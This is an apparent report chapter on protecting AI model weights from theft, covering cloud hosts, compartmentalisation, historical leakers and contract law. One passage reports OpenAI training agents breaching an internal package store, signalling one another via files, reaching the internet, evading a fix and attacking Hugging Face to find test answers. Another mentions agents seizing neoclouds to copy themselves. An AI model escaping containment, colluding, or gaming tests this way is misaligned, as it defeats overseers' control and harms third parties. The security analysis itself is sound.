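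A failure of encryption would be a more extreme common cause. Software companies commonly sign their updates with a method called RSA, so that computers can check where an update came from. A thief who could forge those signatures could pass off malicious software as a genuine update at every holder. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reported unconfirmed rumours on 30 November that researchers had found a way to break the commonly used 2,048-bit keys, and possibly some of the newer methods meant to replace RSA. The largest confirmed result it mentions is for an 896-bit key, which is much easier to break.

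Thefts by different employees can also have a common cause. *AI Security Priorities* describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at American companies. One such programme can place workers at the owner of the weights and at several of its partners. Their decisions to steal would not be independent, and a theft rate of one in 100,000 would not apply to any of them, because they may have sought the jobs in order to steal.

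### The softest holder

The formula assumes that thieves strike at random among the companies holding the weights. This is roughly right for employees, who mostly steal from wherever they happen to work, but a foreign intelligence service can look for the company that is easiest to steal from.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a capable outsider decides to steal a model held by five hosts. An attempt has a 1% chance of success at four of them and a 20% chance at the fifth. If the thief picks one host at random, the average chance of success is 4.8%, and the annual risk of theft is just under 1%. If the thief knows which host is least secure and targets it, the annual risk is 4%. If the thief can try all five in turn, it is 4.6%.

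These inputs are all invented, but the arithmetic affects what an owner should do. If a thief can choose which host to attack, improving security at the four strong hosts does not reduce the risk, and adding another strong host raises it only a little.

Hosts do seem to differ that much. SemiAnalysis tested mainly "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. At some of them, Nanos and colleagues could break out of their rented section of a machine and take control of the rest. They could read other customers' data, including on services that were running AI models to answer requests. At one provider, a series of flaws let them run their own programs on another customer's systems, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. The tests exposed information belonging to banks, universities and AI developers, among others. In one case it belonged to a national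 intelligence agency, and the provider fixed the problem within a week.

The same article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from neoclouds, but that the leading developers take whole machines instead of sharing them and generally give the operator only limited access. The worst flaws let one customer reach another on shared equipment, so they are better evidence about the risk to a neocloud's smaller customers. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies, and alarming findings help it sell that research.

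*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces a September post in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that neoclouds had "limited cybersecurity". He worried that AI agents acting without permission would take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, a risk that counting employees does not capture.

### Holders with less to lose

A host may have weak security because it has little incentive to improve it. If Claude's weights leaked from a small cloud company, Anthropic would lose the exclusive use of its main product, while the cloud company might lose one customer.

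In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) considers computer systems whose reliability depends on how much effort each of several parties chooses to make. In some systems only the total effort matters, as when people build one wall together. In what he calls the weakest-link case, the result depends on whoever makes the least effort, as when each person builds one stretch of the wall and the enemy comes over the lowest part. Protecting copies of a secret is closer to the weakest-link case, at least when the thief can choose which copy to steal.

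To illustrate his argument, suppose that the chance of a leak is e^(−x), where x is the effort of the least careful holder. A holder that would lose V in a leak and pays k for each unit of effort wants to minimise V·e^(−x) + k·x, so it stops adding effort when the chance of a leak has fallen to k/V.

Suppose each unit of security effort costs 1. An owner that would lose 100 from a leak wants a 1% chance of one, while a host that would lose 5 accepts 20%. The owner gains nothing by being more careful than the host, because the thief will target the host, so the chance of a leak settles at 20%. If the two chose jointly, they would weigh a combined loss of 105 against a combined cost of 2 per unit of effort, and would reduce the chance to 2/105, or 1.9%.

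Varian proves that in the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. Lower levels of effort are also stable because no party gains by improving alone, but Varian treats the best stable outcome as the likely one. If parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, since a larger group will probably include a party with higher costs.

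If all the parties are identical, adding more of them creates no shortfall in security. Ten holders that would each lose 100 from a leak would each choose a 1% chance of one, the same chance they would choose if they decided together. An owner should therefore worry less about how many partners it has than about any partner that has much less to lose.

Adding an attacker makes the difference between the owner and the host sharper. In Varian's version, the attacker also compares the cost of effort with the value of success. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to do everything it can. Suppose the ratio is 0.05 for the attacker, 0.01 for the owner and 0.2 for the host. The attacker would give up on the owner but keep attacking the host.

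Varian's model leaves out a large cloud company's other reasons to be careful. Amazon could lose some of its banking and government customers after a leak, so it could have more at stake than a young AI company's entire value. A small host has fewer such customers to lose, and may have limited what it would owe after a leak. According to BizTechReports (2026), the research firm Omdia found that over a third of neoclouds minimise their liability in contracts, and that 43% were trying to hire network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps.

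Owners will also relax their security less than the model predicts. An owner that knows its host's security is weak still has to prevent theft by its own employees and protect unreleased models and research that the host may never receive.

### When a host replaces a risk

This section has so far treated each host as an additional place that holds the weights, but a large cloud company can also replace a less secure data centre that the owner would otherwise use.

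Suppose an owner's data centre has a 3% annual risk of theft and a cloud company's has 1%. Moving the only copy of the weights to the cloud lowers the risk to 1%, while adding a second copy there raises it to 4%. Developers usually need copies for research as well as for customers, so the real risk will often fall between these figures. The owner's engineers still add risk wherever the weights are stored, because someone who steals their passwords may be able to reach the weights.

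Recent evidence shows that a leading developer can fail to keep control of its own systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* gives a timeline. During training in May, agents attacked an internal store of software packages and began leaving files there for one another to find. By 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI discovered this on 4 July and repaired the system, but the agents found another way in within four days, and OpenAI did not detect what they did next until 19 July.

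The agents were looking for the answers to a test, not for weights, but a human thief might have found an unauthorised connection from OpenAI's research machines to the internet just as useful. OpenAI took more than five weeks to notice that connection. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, detected the agents within about four days of their first attack on it.

Once an owner has moved its model to the safest available cloud, however, each further host adds to the risk of theft. An owner that already rents all its machines has no data centre of its own to replace, so it can lower its risk only by moving to a more secure host or using fewer hosts.

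### How long stolen weights stay valuable

The expected loss from theft depends on how likely the theft is and on how much the thief would gain and the owner would lose. The gain and the loss both depend heavily on timing.

A stolen model is most useful while nothing as good is freely available. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so a thief who wanted a hacking tool would have an advantage for longer.

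The value of stealing a model falls faster than the time left before free alternatives catch up. Suppose a model's advantage over them shrinks linearly to zero over *m* months. A thief who takes it *t* months after release gets a total benefit proportional to (*m* − *t*)², so stealing it halfway through yields a quarter of what stealing it on the first day would.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, gives further reasons to doubt that theft is very profitable. A thief who sold access to the model would struggle to match the owner's prices without as many chips. A thief would also learn little from the weights about how the owner trained the model. Another country might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure whether it would if free models are only a couple of months behind.

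Stealing an unreleased model could bring benefits that last after the stolen copy is out of date. Banerjee's example is an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use to build better models of its own. Hosts that only answer customers' requests mostly hold models that are already on sale, so their copies are probably worth less to a thief than the owner's newest models. A host that also rents out machines for training may hold unreleased models too.

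Another reason to worry more about organisations than about individuals is that an intruder who stays in a host's network for two years can take each new version of the model as it arrives. An engineer who copies one file and resigns has only that version, which is soon obsolete.

Rivals can also get much of what they want without stealing weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies concluded that these six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and judged that it significantly shortened development and lowered costs. The companies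 spread their requests over several cloud providers and used unofficial resellers to get around geographic restrictions.

Distillation probably gives a rival less than the weights would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that companies using distillation could produce similar, cheaper models but not replicate the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the imitations might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

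Distillation is probably part of the reason the three-month gap is so short, so it would be a mistake to treat the gap as fixed. The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the NSA, CISA and FBI found that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, telling reporters much the same about Chinese models in general.

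If American developers block distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, and companies that had relied on distillation would have more reason to steal them. Nanos and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that Anthropic's efforts against distillation had already made targets of neoclouds and other companies that run models. If they are right, an owner that protects its model from distillation should expect q to rise at its hosts.

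## Need-to-know rules and dividing a secret into parts

An owner can lower the risk of theft by giving fewer people access to the weights, or by giving each person access to only part of what is worth stealing. Governments have relied on both methods since at least the Second World War, but some of the best-known spies and leakers got past them.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an employer's or government's decision to trust someone with secrets of a given sensitivity, made after checking their past, finances and contacts. Under a need-to-know rule, people receive only the information that their present work requires, however much their employer trusts them. A compartment is a portion of the information that the organisation keeps apart and opens only to people on a separate list.

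Suppose two engineers at an AI company have passed the same background check. Anna needs to handle the weights because she loads models onto servers, but Ben, who chooses training data, does not. If the company keeps its data methods in a separate compartment, Anna cannot read them. When she moves to another team, she keeps her clearance but her need to know ends, so somebody has to remember to remove her access.

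Suppose 100 people can read all of a company's research, and each is equally likely to steal it. If the company removes access for 60 people who do not need it, the expected loss falls by 60%. If it then divides the research into four equal compartments and gives each of the remaining 40 people access to only one, a thief gets a quarter as much, and the expected loss falls to a tenth of the original. This assumes that each compartment is worth a quarter of the whole. A compartment could be worth much less if the parts are only useful together, or much more if it contains the key idea.

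### Research divides more easily than weights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's five-level scale from weights to "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a phone call or a chat at a party, so a company cannot protect them by guarding a few servers. The report therefore makes compartments its central principle, because they limit what a single break-in exposes and reduce the number of people who know everything.

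The paper illustrates its insight security levels (ISLs) with an invented company whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

| Level | How the company separates its teams' secrets | What Dr Chen receives | What a thief gains by taking over her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
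| ISL1 | It doesn't, beyond ordinary login security | The full recipe | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers share research only with those who need it | A summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| ISL3 | Software enforces named compartments and logs transfers between them | A summary that leaves out the techniques | The same, but unusual requests to other compartments raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A summary marked as hers | The same, even with full control of her team's servers |
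| ISL5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary carried over by hand | The same, and reaching the recipe takes a separate operation |

Unlike Dr Chen, who can do her job with a summary, a server needs the full weights to answer customers. A model produces each token by passing numbers through all of its layers, the successive steps of its calculation, so whoever serves the model needs every layer loaded on machines that can exchange results quickly.

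An owner can still withhold the training data and training methods from a host, which needs only the weights, the architecture and the code that runs them. This separation is imperfect because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, weights can reveal some of those methods. An owner can also give each host only the models that host sells, so that a break-in at a small cloud company selling a cheap model doesn't expose the owner's best one.

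At ISL5, the report recommends using different suppliers for different compartments, so that compromising one supplier does not expose everything. But adding suppliers can increase the risk to model weights if each supplier hosts the same model, because a thief could then steal it from any of them.

### Splitting one model between companies

An owner could split a stored model into two files that each look like noise and are useless alone. It would generate a random file as long as the weights, give that file to one company, and give another company the weights scrambled with it. But this protects only a copy that nobody is running. Encrypting the weights and storing the key elsewhere gives much the same protection, and the key is far smaller than a random file.

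To serve customers, two companies could each run half of a model's layers. One would run the early layers and send its results to the other, which would finish the calculation and send back the next token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the companies would have to repeat this exchange for every token.

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the two sites are that far apart, the round trip adds at least 10 milliseconds to each token, which would slow a model from 100 tokens a second for each customer to at most 50. The machines can work on other customers' requests in the meantime, but every customer waits longer.

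Giving each company half of every layer would be far slower. If a model had 100 layers and the companies had to exchange results twice in each, every token would need 200 exchanges, which would add up to one second of travel time at the same distance. A 1,000-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

Half of a model's layers cannot produce useful answers alone, but a thief could try to train replacements for the missing ones, probably for much less than the cost of a whole new model. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token. RAND warned in 2024 that stealing perhaps 25% of such a model's weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities, though it was not clear that 1% would be of any real use. If that is right, splitting such a model among four companies could still leave each with enough weights to be dangerous.

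Splitting also gives thieves more places to steal from. Suppose two companies each have an independent 1% annual risk of theft. If one of them holds the whole model, the chance that it is stolen in a given year is 1%. If each holds half, the chance that both halves are stolen that year is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is stolen is almost 2%. Splitting therefore reduces the expected loss only if half the model is worth less than half as much as the whole. Splitting the model between two sites at the same company would help less, because one administrator might be able to reach both.

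Splitting the weights among Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also face a commercial obstacle, because they compete for the same customers and each would have to depend on a rival to answer every request.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Because weights are hard to divide, their owner has to rely more on limiting how many copies exist and how many people can access them. RAND treated keeping weights in a few monitored places as a precondition for many other controls. At SL2, a company should either prevent its staff from making unprotected copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, it should have only a small number of central copies, such as one each for training, research and serving customers. Making another full copy should require approval from several people, including a senior executive.

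RAND also gave specific limits for SL3:

- At most 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- At most 20 may make copies.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to about the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argued that better software can ease the conflict, since most people who work with a model need to use its weights but not to read them.

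The SL3 measures include the line "No third-party service has access to the weights," which is hard to reconcile with how owners sell their models. The same list allows a company to store weights with a cloud provider if it uses a network reserved for sensitive data and machines that it does not share with other organisations. RAND presumably does not count this storage as giving the provider access. That is reasonable if the provider cannot read the machines' memory. If it can, an owner that limits copying to 20 of its own people may have overlooked a larger group at the provider who could also copy the weights.

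### Klaus Fuchs and a partner's vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, passed the secrets of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while helping to build it. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, moved to the United States in 1943, and received a 14-year sentence from a British court in 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history.

Britain gave Fuchs security clearance despite doubts about him. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts that MI5, the domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but that Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him. During the war, Britain cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime.

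Officials also tried to apply need-to-know. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls recalling that they told him not to explain to Fuchs what the work was about. He replied that Fuchs would be no use to him without knowing. Peierls was right, and a basic limit of the rule is that it cannot keep a secret from a spy whose job requires knowing it.

Fuchs went to America with the British mission and gave secrets to a Soviet courier there. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, nineteen British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that its security service, MI5, had cleared them all, and the Americans did not investigate them. MI5 had doubts about Fuchs but did not share them. One of its officers thought he would be safer in America because he would find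 it hard to meet communists there, and advised in 1944 against mentioning his "proclivities" to the Americans.

The Americans repeated the mistake after the war. In October 1947 a British office asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for another visit. The commission did so 16 days later without asking the FBI to investigate him. Its policy was to accept British clearances, just as Britain accepted American ones.

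Groves had divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, and most of its workers never knew they were helping to build a bomb. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss their work more freely, because the design depended on it. The compartments kept the secret from factory workers in Tennessee but not from Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, where scientists put its parts together.

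### Edward Snowden and the administrator's reach

In 2013 Edward Snowden worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had a top-secret clearance, and the agency had both compartments and a need-to-know rule. He had also worked as a systems administrator, a job that involves keeping computers running for people in many programmes. He could browse and copy files unrelated to his own work, and he gathered many of them with ordinary software that downloads web pages automatically. A committee of the US House of Representatives later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents.

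The need-to-know rule failed because the NSA did not enforce it on its system administrators. US agencies had also put much more intelligence on shared networks after the September 2001 attacks, so an administrator could find more.

After the leak, the NSA said it would cut the number of its system administrators by 90%. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency could not show it had reduced the number of people with privileged access, because it had no reliable count of how many it had started with.

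### Jack Teixeira and the warnings nobody passed on

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and he too had a top-secret clearance. From 2022 he posted military secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on Discord, apparently to impress his friends. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

Jack Teixeira's Air National Guard unit had a need-to-know rule, and his superiors knew he was breaking it. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The next month his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into such material. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. He kept his access until his arrest that April.

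The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, and that telling them everything might have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general concluded that these briefings had made it less clear who needed to know what.

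A properly enforced need-to-know rule could have stopped Snowden and Teixeira from reading most of what they took, but it could have stopped Fuchs only by taking him off the project. Like Fuchs, an engineer who loads weights onto servers needs access to do the job, so an employer has to rely on vetting and on tools that make copying difficult. A technician or administrator at a host is closer to Snowden or Teixeira. The host can remove that person's access to the weights without making the job impossible, provided the system enforces the limit rather than relying on colleagues to report a breach.

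### What AI companies have adopted

The most detailed public account of compartments at an AI developer is a July 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI. The article cited unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a system OpenAI called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, and only colleagues with access to the o1 model could discuss it while the company was developing it, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, partly to protect weights.

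OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. But OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which tenting does not prevent. Tenting works better against employees who might sell a research method or take one to a competitor.

There is less evidence about other developers. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged, without a survey, that most frontier developers might already be using many of the measures the paper sets out for its lower levels, which include informal need-to-know sharing at ISL2.

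They also warned that a company's own AI tools can undermine its compartments. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret to an engineer on another team who only asked for help with a bug. A company that gives much of its programming work to AI agents therefore has to apply need-to-know rules to the agents as well as to their users.

### What secrecy costs

Some OpenAI employees found the restrictions almost impossible to work with, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Teams that cannot see each other's results may also repeat each other's experiments, which is expensive when an experiment occupies thousands of chips.

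Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, supervised a group of young technicians who did calculations for the bomb without knowing what they were for. Once he got permission to tell them, they began improving the methods and working nights without supervision. He recalled that they had finished three problems in the previous nine months and then nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. This is one man's memory, and other changes must have helped, but it suggests that the losses from need-to-know rules can be much larger than the time people spend asking for permission.

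Secrecy can also lead to deaths. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. It later learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not add the two men to the government's watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission criticised the agencies' need-to-know culture and called for a "need-to-share" culture instead. Rules against sharing were only part of the problem, since officials also misunderstood what the rules allowed and failed to notice how important their information was.

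An AI company could make a similar mistake if its security staff knew of a break-in at one host but could not tell the engineers who were about to send a new model there. Organizations therefore usually need to share information about threats more widely than the secrets it helps to protect.

Stricter vetting harms some innocent people. Kassimeris and Price describe how MI5 tapped the phones and opened the letters of scientists who had known Fuchs, and how new security measures pushed some researchers out of secret work. Peierls also came under suspicion. An AI company that hires from all over the world could easily harm innocent employees with relatives in China in the same way.

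The loss of productivity should be smaller for weights than for research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when a company protects insights, which are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories. Few employees need to copy a model's weights, so removing that ability from the rest disrupts little work. The experts they consulted largely agreed that the strictest measures were both expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

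### Why an owner cannot easily check a partner's rules

An owner can examine its own access lists, but it mostly has to rely on what a host shows it about access there, such as a written policy, an auditor's certificate or a list of people authorised to handle the owner's model. That list may leave out administrators and others who could reach the weights without formal permission. The NSA struggled to count such people among its own staff, and an outside company would find it harder to count them at a host such as Amazon.

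The host also decides what access its employees need. Its administrators may look after thousands of machines for many customers, so their permissions can cover a whole group of machines even if only some hold the owner's weights. To check whether those permissions are too broad, the owner would have to see how the host organises its defences and perhaps how it serves other customers, which the host has good reasons to refuse.

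Even a customer with full access to the host's records would not learn everything. The warnings about Teixeira were in his superiors' memories and a few internal memos. A host is unlikely to tell a customer that it doubts one of its engineers, because it could lose the contract and might wrong an innocent employee. MI5 kept quiet about Fuchs even though Britain and the United States were wartime allies.

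At SL3, RAND wants the owner to ensure that any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material is about as secure as the owner. Reading the supplier's policy is not enough to meet that standard. The owner would learn more by asking for a test in which a trusted outsider tries to reach the weights from an ordinary administrator's account.

An owner can also withhold information that a host's staff do not need. Technicians can replace a failed part without knowing which company's model runs on the machine. A code name on the work order would make it harder for a dishonest technician to find a particular company's model, though the administrators who assign the machines would still know where it runs.

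## What contracts and the law can do

An owner that cannot see inside a host's data centre can negotiate the right to inspect it, and payment if the weights leak. The leading developers keep their hosting contracts private, so outsiders don't know which of these terms Anthropic or OpenAI obtained. But companies in many industries use similar terms, and the US military has about a decade of experience with how well its suppliers comply with them.

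### What each clause changes

| Clause | What it changes | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The host may run the weights for customers but not copy them for its own research | Physically stop anyone from making a copy |
| Named personnel | The owner approves each person who handles the weights | Cover people who can reach the machines without permission, unless the contract counts them |
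| Vetting | The host checks those people's backgrounds | Guarantee that the owner hears about doubts |
| Right to audit | The owner or an outsider tests the host's security | Show what happens between audits |
| Breach notice | The host must warn the owner by a deadline | Produce a warning about a theft the host has missed |
| Duties passed down | The host's subcontractors accept the same terms | Make a distant subcontractor easy to check |
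| Deletion at the end | The host erases its copies and certifies that it has | Prove that no copy remains |
| Damages | The host pays for some of the owner's loss | Bring the weights back |
| Cap on liability | The host's payment has an upper limit | Protect the owner at all |

Damages clauses and liability caps determine who pays for the losses after a theft. The other clauses can make a theft less likely, or limit how much a thief takes, provided the host obeys them and the owner can detect any breach.

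The most valuable contract term for an AI developer is the right to audit its partner. Large cloud companies normally give customers an independent auditor's report instead of letting thousands of customers send their own inspectors. This is sensible, since inspectors are also outsiders in the building, but the report may not cover the machines that run one developer's model. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European Union banks' contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access and inspection. An AI developer could cite this as a precedent when asking for the same rights.

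A contract's breach-notice requirement is more useful to the owner of the weights if the deadline runs from when the host suspects an intrusion. If it runs from when the host confirms that someone took the weights, the owner may hear nothing for weeks. Hugging Face, for example, knew about its July 2026 break-in before it knew what the intruder had taken. Earlier notice will bring some false alarms, but it lets the owner hold back its next model until the host has dealt with the problem.

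Passing duties down to a host's subcontractors matters because the owner usually has no contract with them and so cannot sue them for breach of contract. Deletion is easier to enforce if the host's stored copies were encrypted from the start, because the owner can then destroy the key. Destroying the key does not affect any copy someone made of the weights after the host's machines decrypted them.

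### Why damages cannot repair the loss

Standard cloud contracts cap the damages a provider owes. Amazon's ordinary customer agreement limits most claims to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A developer that spends billions can presumably negotiate a higher cap.

The amount the host must pay after a leak affects how careful it is, as well as who bears the loss. In the earlier example based on Hal Varian's model, the chance of a leak settled at 20% because the host would lose only 5 from one, against the owner's 100. Suppose the contract makes the host pay the owner 47.5 after a leak. Each side would then lose 52.5 and aim for a chance of 1/52.5, or 1.9%, which is the level they would choose if they decided together. If the payment were capped at 5, the host would lose 10 and the chance would settle at 10%. A host that had to pay the full 100 would be very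 careful, but the owner would then have no financial reason to protect its own copy.

This assumes that the owner can prove where the leak came from, which is hard if five hosts hold identical files. If the owner could prove its case only half the time, the host would expect to pay 23.75 instead of 47.5, and the chance of a leak would rise to about 3.5%. The host also has to be able to pay, and a company worth $2 billion couldn't keep a promise to pay $20 billion.

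Even if the owner recovers full damages, the thief still has the model. A court can order a known thief to destroy a copy, but it can't do this when the holder is unidentified or lives outside its jurisdiction. Damages also don't compensate everyone who is harmed. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would have no rights under the hosting contract, and the owner's damages would mostly cover its own lost business. A hosting contract is therefore most useful before the host receives the weights.

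### Trade-secret law and careless sharing

If the weights are a trade secret, their owner can sue people it has no contract with, such as a thief's new employer. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions for a trade secret. The information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

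An owner can lose trade-secret protection by sharing weights with someone who has no duty to keep them confidential, but not by sharing them with a host that has agreed to do so. The US Supreme Court stated this principle in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, and later cases show that an owner can lose protection even with a contract. Convolve, a small technology company, explained its disk-drive methods to Compaq and Seagate under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement protected information given in meetings only if Convolve sent a written notice within 20 days. Convolve failed to do this for some of the information, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost its trade-secret rights in that information.

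An AI developer could make a similar mistake by letting the host's duty of confidentiality expire while the host still has backups, or by explaining a model's architecture on a call that the contract doesn't cover. Choosing hosts carelessly could also weaken the developer's legal claim, because a defendant would look for the worst-protected copy and argue that an owner who left its weights there had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

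The standard doesn't require perfection, though. The jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets even after hearing that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents.

An owner that wins can recover its losses and the thief's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the seizure of stolen material without warning the person who has it. Seizure could work well against an engineer with a single portable drive at home, but it would be nearly useless after a leak like LLaMA's, because weights that anyone can download soon stop being secret.

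### Self-assessment by US defence contractors

The US Defense Department has used many of these terms on a large scale. Its standard clause for contracts involving sensitive but unclassified military information, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that keep such information on their own networks to follow a published security standard, NIST SP 800-171, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

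The duties pass down to subcontractors that need the protected information for their work, and outside cloud providers must meet requirements equivalent to the government's "moderate" standard for cloud services (Federal Register, 2016). A contractor may not share the information with a subcontractor that refuses the clause, according to a 2018 department presentation quoted by the software vendor Exostar. Under DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a reported incident is not by itself evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate. AI developers would do well to copy that term, since a host that expects a lawsuit has a reason to delay reporting an incident.

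These terms are good, but for years the department left contractors to judge their own compliance. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) began with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out of the sample because their contracts had expired or they kept no controlled unclassified information on their own networks. At the other nine, the auditors found deficiencies that included weak passwords, unfixed flaws, and access that did not match people's duties, which is a failure of need-to-know. The auditors had not chosen the 26 at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all contractors.

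The department had also managed its contracts poorly. Its contracting offices had no process for checking a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the agency nor the contractor acted promptly.

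Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents. If all 126 belonged to the group of 12,075, only about 1% of that group reported an incident. Many of the others held nothing sensitive, but given what the auditors found, some incidents probably went unnoticed or unreported.

Problems continued after the 2019 audit. Between 2018 and 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General issued five audits on contractors' inconsistent compliance. In one of them, from 2022, it warned that a new rule on assessing contractors did not apply to existing contracts, so weaknesses at companies holding those contracts could remain undetected. The Justice Department meanwhile began investigating whether contractors had certified their security accurately, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*.

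Many US defense contractors doubt their own cybersecurity scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors in which only 65% were very or extremely confident that their self-assessed score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier and 94% in 2024. The average score was 51 out of a possible 110, the highest in five years. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells help with compliance, but contractors had little reason to understate their confidence.

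The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began phasing in on 10 November 2025. In the first phase, contractors still assessed themselves. The second phase, due a year later, would have required independent assessors for some contracts, and by November 2028 every contract would have required certification at one of three levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

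On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to start. The department's technology office (DoD CIO) said self-assessment would stay in place during a review meant to lower barriers for smaller companies. Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments from active contracts, but the original clause remained enforceable, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

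Cost was the main argument for the pause, but outside assessments were only part of the cost. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, notes that many of the 997 responses to the department's request for comment contained complaints about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. Contractors had needed much of this for years to comply with the original clause. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the department that self-assessment had already failed. By late October a task force was considering a narrower restart, but the department had not approved one.

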